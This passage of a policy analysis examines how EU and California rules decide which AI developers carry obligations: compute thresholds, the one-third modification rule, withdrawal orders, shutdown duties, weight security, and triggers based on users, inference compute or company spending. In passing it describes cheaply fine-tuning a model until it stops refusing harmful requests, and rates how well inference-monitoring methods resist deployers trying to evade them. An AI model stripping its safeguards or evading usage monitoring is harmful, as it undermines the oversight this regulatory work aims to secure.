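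Kimi K3, a newer model, does not have that extra time. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot calls it the largest open-weight system in the world, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Reuters, 2026). *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company released the weights on 27 July.

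Kimi K3's parameter count is not enough to determine whether its training crossed 10^25 FLOP. Training would have reached that threshold after about 600 billion tokens if the model used every parameter for each token, but only after about 33 trillion if it used 50 billion parameters for each token.

Moonshot probably can't use the open-source exemption in either case. *Η κινεζική Moonshot αλλάζει τους κανόνες της AI* (Νιάκα, 2026) reports that the company asks for commercial licences for large-scale use, a condition that disqualifies a licence under the guidelines. Moonshot would then have to provide the EU with full documentation and appoint a representative there, even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold.

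EuroProspects objects that providers declare their own open-source status and compute, and argues that regulators are even less likely to catch violations involving open-source models. That may be true of the paperwork, but anyone can read an open licence, count the parameters in a published file and test the model, which outsiders can't do with a closed one.

### When another company becomes the provider

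Companies often train an open-weight model further for their own purposes. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier's threshold is:

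(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At six operations per parameter per token, the modifier would have to train all 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. This would take the original cluster of 11,700 H100 chips 30 days.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. A hospital group that trains the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. Training on 10 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/500. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

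A modifier that can't find or estimate the original model's training compute uses a substitute threshold. If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The modifier of the example model would reach it after about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A modifier planning a large training run therefore has a reason to estimate the original compute, and the provider of a very large model can help its customers by publishing it.

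If the modifier crosses the threshold, the modified model is in the systemic-risk tier too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, but its documentation need only cover the changes. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including fine-tuning that removes refusals.

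If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the weights may never leave the developer's machines. The guidelines also call control of the weights an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer modified the model. If the developer did, the result is another version of the developer's own model.

The one-third rule can miss the modifications that increase danger most. Suppose someone trains the example model on 10 million tokens of harmful requests with helpful answers, until it stops refusing them. That takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Several moderate changes can also add up to a large one. If three companies in turn each add 10^25 FLOP, the final version has been trained with a total of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but no company used more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines do not specify whether to add their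 contributions together.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes judging a modified model by how its behaviour has changed. Under that approach, a company that removed a model's refusals could count as having created a new model, even if it used almost no compute. The Commission's underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed significantly, which is also closer to behaviour than to compute. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could perhaps treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute, though modifiers would have little warning.

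Compute has the advantage that a modifier can calculate it before training. To measure a change in behaviour, the modifier would have to run the original and modified models through the same tests, and the regulator would have to choose the tests and decide how large a difference matters. That is a lot to ask of every small company that fine-tunes a model. A new legal label would also do little about an anonymous person who removes the safeguards and uploads the result.

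A company can also become the provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, and another company builds it into a product sold there, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A small software firm could therefore have Article 55 duties for a model it had no part in training.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the 10^26 threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that adds 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuning of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model originally trained with 10^26 operations, that compute threshold is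 close to the EU's one-third.

### What an order to withdraw a model achieves

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model when "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider of a model in the systemic-risk tier offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and keeps restriction, withdrawal and recall for serious cases.

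These terms come from product law, and the Act defines two of them only for AI systems, the products built on models. *Article 3* defines withdrawing a system as "any measure aiming to" keep it from being supplied further, and recalling one as any measure aiming to get it back or disable it. If a court applied these definitions to models, the provider of an open-weight model might comply by making a serious attempt, even one with little chance of success.

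An order can work almost immediately when a developer runs every copy of a model itself. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing access for everyone because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access around the end of the month, after the government relaxed the controls.

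This was an American export-control order, not a withdrawal under the AI Act, but it shows how much a government can do when one company controls access to a model. Such an order can also affect people it doesn't cover. This one concerned only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. An EU order could have a narrower effect, because it would concern the EU market and the developer could keep serving customers elsewhere.

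Even if a cloud company or customer hosts the copies, the Commission sends its request to the provider. The provider can stop supplying updates, end the licence and tell the host to delete the weights. A large cloud company would probably comply within days. A customer whose production line depends on the model might refuse, and the provider might then have to sue. Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the customer unless the customer has become a provider, for instance under the one-third rule. The Act's separate rules on AI systems might still apply to the customer's product.

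Withdrawing an open-weight model has the least effect. The Commission could have the provider take down the file and stop releasing new versions. Companies that care about their legal position would then probably stop using the model in the EU, but the people most likely to misuse it would have little reason to stop.

Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the model's weights remained free to download, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS. CEPS wants the EU to place duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This could slow the spread of a dangerous model in its first days, when most people would look for it there. But CEPS points out that files also circulate through mirrors and torrents, which no single platform controls, and platform duties would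 not affect files people have already saved.

CEPS also estimates that open models trail comparable closed ones by about six months. If that is right, ordering a developer to withdraw a closed model because of a dangerous ability may only delay wide access to that ability. The delay is still useful if banks, hospitals and software companies use it to prepare.

The control that lets a developer recall a model can also drive customers away. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the June shutdown deeply affected how European companies think about foreign suppliers, and that more of them are using Chinese open-weight models, which are also much cheaper. A company that hosts its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will switch it off overnight, but the EU can't easily switch that copy off either.

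### California's shutdown duty, proposed and dropped

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to have the ability to shut it down. The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model's training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled the model or derivative. Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software.

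The duty therefore did not extend to weights that strangers had downloaded. This answers part of the complaint that the bill required the impossible of open-source developers. But the bill did not define control, so it was less clear whether a developer would have needed to be able to stop a copy running under contract on a customer's computers.

Another part of the bill would have set a stricter rule for open-weight developers. It would have prohibited a developer from making a model public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Developers would also have had to test for dangers that could arise when other people modified the model. Both rules would have applied when a developer was deciding whether to publish, while it still controlled every copy of the weights.

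SB 53 contains no shutdown duty. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not requiring them to have that ability. The enacted text, as archived by AGORA, omits even the disclosure requirement.

Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for copying. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights, but the law does not require it to be able to shut down copies afterwards. The emergency shutdown orders that Newsom's office proposed in November 2026 would work well on a developer's own servers but hardly at all on downloaded weights.

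### Why security matters most before release

When a model's weights are stolen or published, they end up on machines that the developer does not control. A company that publishes a model can finish its tests first and release the version with the best safeguards, but a thief may take an earlier version that the company has not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests.

A developer can't correct a stolen copy of its model, so security has to be in place as soon as there are weights worth stealing, which may be months before release. The developer can correct most other failures after they happen, for example by repeating a poor evaluation, rewriting a false report or retraining a flawed model that it still hosts.

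SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections in place before training began, appropriate against sophisticated attackers with significant resources. SB 53 leaves the protections to large developers' frameworks, which must cover the security of "unreleased model weights". The statute does not define "unreleased", but the sensible reading includes the weights of a model that customers use only through the developer's servers, since the developer has provided access to the model without releasing its weights.

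The EU's AI Office considers that every provider in the systemic-risk tier must report stolen weights, including those that did not sign the Code of Practice. An early report gives the likely targets of an attack time to prepare and lets officials check whether other companies with similarly valuable weights have the same weakness, though it can't retrieve the stolen copy.

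## Could obligations depend on the scale of use instead of training?

They could, and the AI Act already lets the Commission consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to place it in the systemic-risk tier. But a count of users can miss thousands of copies working for one customer. Measuring inference compute would include those copies, but a rule based on it is hard to enforce on hardware the regulator can't see. A third option is to regulate the company, which would cover all of a developer's own models and copies but not the copies other people run.

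Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that matches the rule's purpose, and then to consider how early the figure can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Citing AI policy in New York, they warn that a rule may have little effect if a company alone decides whether the rule covers it.

### Counting users

Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This is only one factor the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The number of registered end-users is another, but the Act sets no threshold for it. By contrast, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP enters the systemic-risk tier automatically.

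A large number of users probably could not justify designation by itself. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular model without such capabilities would have a good argument against designation. Recital 111 supports the opposite reading, because it describes a model as presenting systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to use reach as one criterion among several.

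They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing into a chatbot or sending requests through an API, the interface that other software uses. Someone who reads an AI-written article or receives an automated decision does not count. If such people counted, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

Under the proposal, any organisation that serves enough users would report three monthly figures for each general-purpose model it offers:

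- registered users of its apps and websites;
- unique internet addresses, for people who use them without registering;
- customers who use the model through its API.

A user would count only after making more than a minimum number of requests, which excludes people who tried the model once. The regulator would add up each model's figures across all organisations that offer it. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting duty to start at thousands of users and to apply to hundreds of organisations. They suggest treating reach as a relevant factor only when a model has millions of users.

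Whoever serves a model would have to report its use, even if someone else developed it. This would include a company that hosts Meta's Llama for paying customers. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require these reports. They reject two easier ways to measure use. Download counts don't show how many people use a model in a given month, and survey respondents often don't know which model an app uses.

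Some users would count twice. Suppose a company builds a travel app on another company's model, and 500,000 people use the app. The model's developer reports one API customer and the travel company reports 500,000 users, so the total is 500,001. Somebody who uses the same model through two hosts also counts twice. Röttger and colleagues think the effect is negligible, but they have no data on it. They may be too optimistic about models built into many apps, since one person might use five of them. Still, without the travel company's report, the app's 500,000 users would count as one.

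A bigger problem is that a customer can run many agents with no human users. The table compares two ways of using the earlier examples' 400-billion-parameter model over 30 days. The assumptions are 500 tokens per answer for people and a steady 50 tokens a second per agent.

| | 10,000 people who each ask ten questions | One customer running 10,000 agents nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Users counted | 10,000 | 1 |
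| Tokens written | 50 million | 1.3 trillion |
| Inference compute | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP |

The customer with the agents uses about 26,000 times as much of the model but counts as a single user. Röttger and colleagues considered counting API requests instead but decided against it because one user may make many. That makes sense for their main concerns, bias and influence, where the number of people matters more than the number of requests. But ignoring request volume also removes the best sign that a customer is running many copies.

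The people the agents affect would not count either. If the 10,000 agents processed insurance claims for a million people, those people would be exposed to the model only indirectly. Röttger and colleagues also leave out whether a model is used in a critical setting such as a hospital or a bank, so a hundred copies in a power company's control room would hardly affect the measure.

A user count would also be a poor measure of how many copies of a model a developer runs internally. If 3,000 employees use an unreleased model, the count is 3,000 whether they run 3,000 copies or 300,000.

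Developers also can't count a model's users before release. A model might become popular a year later, when it is too late for the developer to change its training data. Whether the obligations apply could then change from month to month as people adopt the model or switch to newer ones.

### Metering inference

A trigger based on inference compute would cover the 10,000 agents. A law could, for example, place extra duties on any company that used more than 10^24 FLOP a month to run copies of one model. The customer in the table would just cross that threshold, while the 10,000 people together would use 1/25,000 of it. *Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 review, found no obligation tied to inference in the EU's compute threshold, Biden's revoked order or the UK's emerging code of practice.

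The number of copies that a given amount of compute can run depends on the model. If a model with a third as many parameters could do the same work, 10^24 FLOP a month would run nearly 30,000 agents instead of nearly 10,000. Ansari warns that any rule that uses compute to identify capable systems will weaken in this way as models become more efficient. Counting tokens would track the number of copies more directly, but a small model's tokens would count the same as a large one's.

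Companies that sell access to models already collect most of the figures. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of these methods build on technology already in commercial use. One is the token count that these companies record for each request to bill for it.

Another is the rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer can make. In May 2026 Anthropic's published limits ranged from 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier to 4,000 in a higher one. If each agent makes two requests a minute, these limits allow 25 and 2,000 agents. Commercial limits therefore already restrict how many copies a customer can run, but the company sets them and can raise them at any time.

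Billing meters give a regulator little assurance that the figures are true. Of the five remaining methods, two need perhaps two or three years of further work, two need roughly five to ten years of research and development, and one is speculative. One of the methods five to ten years away is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Researchers have worked out the concept, but producing the proofs is still far too slow and expensive for the largest models. For now, a regulator would largely have to trust the company's own count.

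*Beyond Training* also rates how well each method withstands people who try to defeat it. The table shows how many of the twenty methods it rates adequate against users, and how many against deployers, the organisations that run a model and serve its output.

| Who tries to defeat it | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability (state level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

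The deployer figures matter more for a legal trigger because the law would rely on deployers to report how much they run. A state-level deployer can use its own data centres, where a commercial platform's meters, filters and rate limits have no effect. Seventeen of the methods are inadequate against such a deployer, and three help only partly.

This is a harsh test for a domestic law, which mostly has to deal with companies that want to stay in business. But only two methods are adequate even against a moderately capable deployer. One is secure hardware that certifies which model it ran, and the AI companies don't yet offer it through their ordinary services. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated how close seven of the methods were to deployment and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings in the table.

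The loss of privacy depends on what the law requires. A monthly usage total for each customer would show that a customer was running thousands of copies of a model, but not whether the copies were translating menus or looking for software flaws. Finding that out would require examining the requests themselves, which Ansari considers closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy law in the EU and elsewhere would allow this. Secure hardware could in principle certify facts about a request without revealing its contents, but no legal framework yet exists for requiring it.

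The largest gap is inference on people's own hardware, because no platform records the use when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Cloud records don't cover a company's own machines either, and the secure chip meters that Ansari assessed are still years away. Electricity use gives a rough upper limit on how many copies a data centre could be running, but it can't be used to distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

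Small operators would stay below the threshold even if they all reported honestly. A thousand organisations that each run 100 copies would run 100,000 in total, but each would be far below a threshold equivalent to 10,000 copies.

The copies of a model that a developer runs internally are also on hardware that outsiders can't see, but in this case the regulator knows which company to ask. If the summaries of internal risk that California receives also had to include the monthly total of tokens used internally, the state could estimate how many copies a company was running.

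### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing obligations on the company instead of the model. Their sample legal wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. A covered company's duties could extend to all its risky activities, whether or not any of its models had crossed a threshold.

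They compare AI developers with banks. What a drug company does after shipping a pill usually doesn't make that pill more dangerous, so American law regulates drugs product by product. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A developer that goes from running 100 copies of a model to 100,000, or gives the copies new permissions, is more like the bank because it increases the risk without changing the weights.

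Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A company-level rule could cover such a system even if every model in it were far below 10^25 FLOP, and it could also cover internal use. They give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the staff, strategies and other systems involved.

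This approach also avoids some questions about what to count. If models begin to learn continuously while people use them, a training-compute rule will have to specify whether running every copy counts as training. A company-level rule does not have to specify that or define what counts as a new model. The company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models.

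Under the proposal, the company might also have to disclose major decisions between those reports if they were likely to add substantial capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Running a hundred times as many copies could be such a decision. A legislature that wanted to ensure that such an increase was disclosed would have to write that into the law, because the $1 billion trigger does not count copies. Copies affect the trigger only through the money the company spends on running them for AI research.

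One objection is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already deal with this by looking at who controls the subsidiaries. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

The objection that a company spending much less may produce a dangerous model is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a lean company could cross California's compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion.

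Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic company-level thresholds such as the number of employees. They argued that these could miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and could cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying AI out. Counting only spending on AI development largely avoids covering those huge companies, but it could still miss the small developers.

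*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, which would deal with cheap but capable models. Its definition covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. But this brings back the difficulty that nobody can test a model before it exists.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They write that strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models might become conceivable, but that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

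SB 53 partly regulates companies rather than individual models, because its heaviest duties depend on revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American bills often combine a high training-compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

But the revenue test applies only to a company that has trained a frontier model or started to, and SB 53 requires it to manage catastrophic risks only from frontier models. A large developer could run 100,000 copies of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without having to cover those copies in its risk framework. In a version described by Ball and Ramakrishnan that would close this gap, one model above 10^26 operations would bring the developer under the law, and its duties would then extend to its other activities.

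Revenue and spending thresholds can also cover different companies. A start-up with $3 billion from investors, no sales and no affiliates might spend $2 billion on developing AI in a year. It would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold but, without revenue, would not be a large frontier developer under California law, however many copies of its models it ran internally.

None of these company-level tests covers a business that only runs models. A bank that runs 50,000 copies of a downloaded model on its own servers has not developed a model, so it would have no duties under the $1 billion trigger, even if it spent more than that on chips. If the bank rented the copies from the developer instead, the law could at least require the developer to monitor customers that large.

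### Using more than one trigger

The table compares the three alternatives with training compute.

| Trigger | Available before release? | Can outsiders verify it? | Sensitive to the number of copies? | Effective for open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Partly, from cloud and energy records | No | Yes for duties before publication, hardly at all afterwards |
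| Users | No | Partly, from the records of whoever serves the model | Only if more copies mean more users | Partly, because large hosts can report but private copies go uncounted |
| Inference compute | Only for internal use | Partly for cloud services, poorly for private hardware | Yes, but also to the size of the model | Only for copies on commercial platforms |
| The company's AI spending | Yes | Mostly, from its accounts, though what counts as AI development is open to dispute | Hardly, though the duties themselves can cover copies | Yes for the developer's duties before publication, no for other people's copies |

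A law could use more than one measure. Before release, when a model has no users to count, training compute or company spending could determine who has to evaluate it. After release, inference compute could determine when the developer has to test the model again, perhaps with larger teams of copies. The customer with 10,000 agents could then trigger a new test despite adding only one user. The number of users would be a better trigger for studies of political slant or stereotypes, because those harms grow with the audience.

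Basing obligations on the scale of use would work best for models that run on the developer's own servers or on a large commercial platform. The developer of an open-weight model would have to run the larger tests before publishing the weights, because use could not be counted reliably enough afterward to show when the tests were due.
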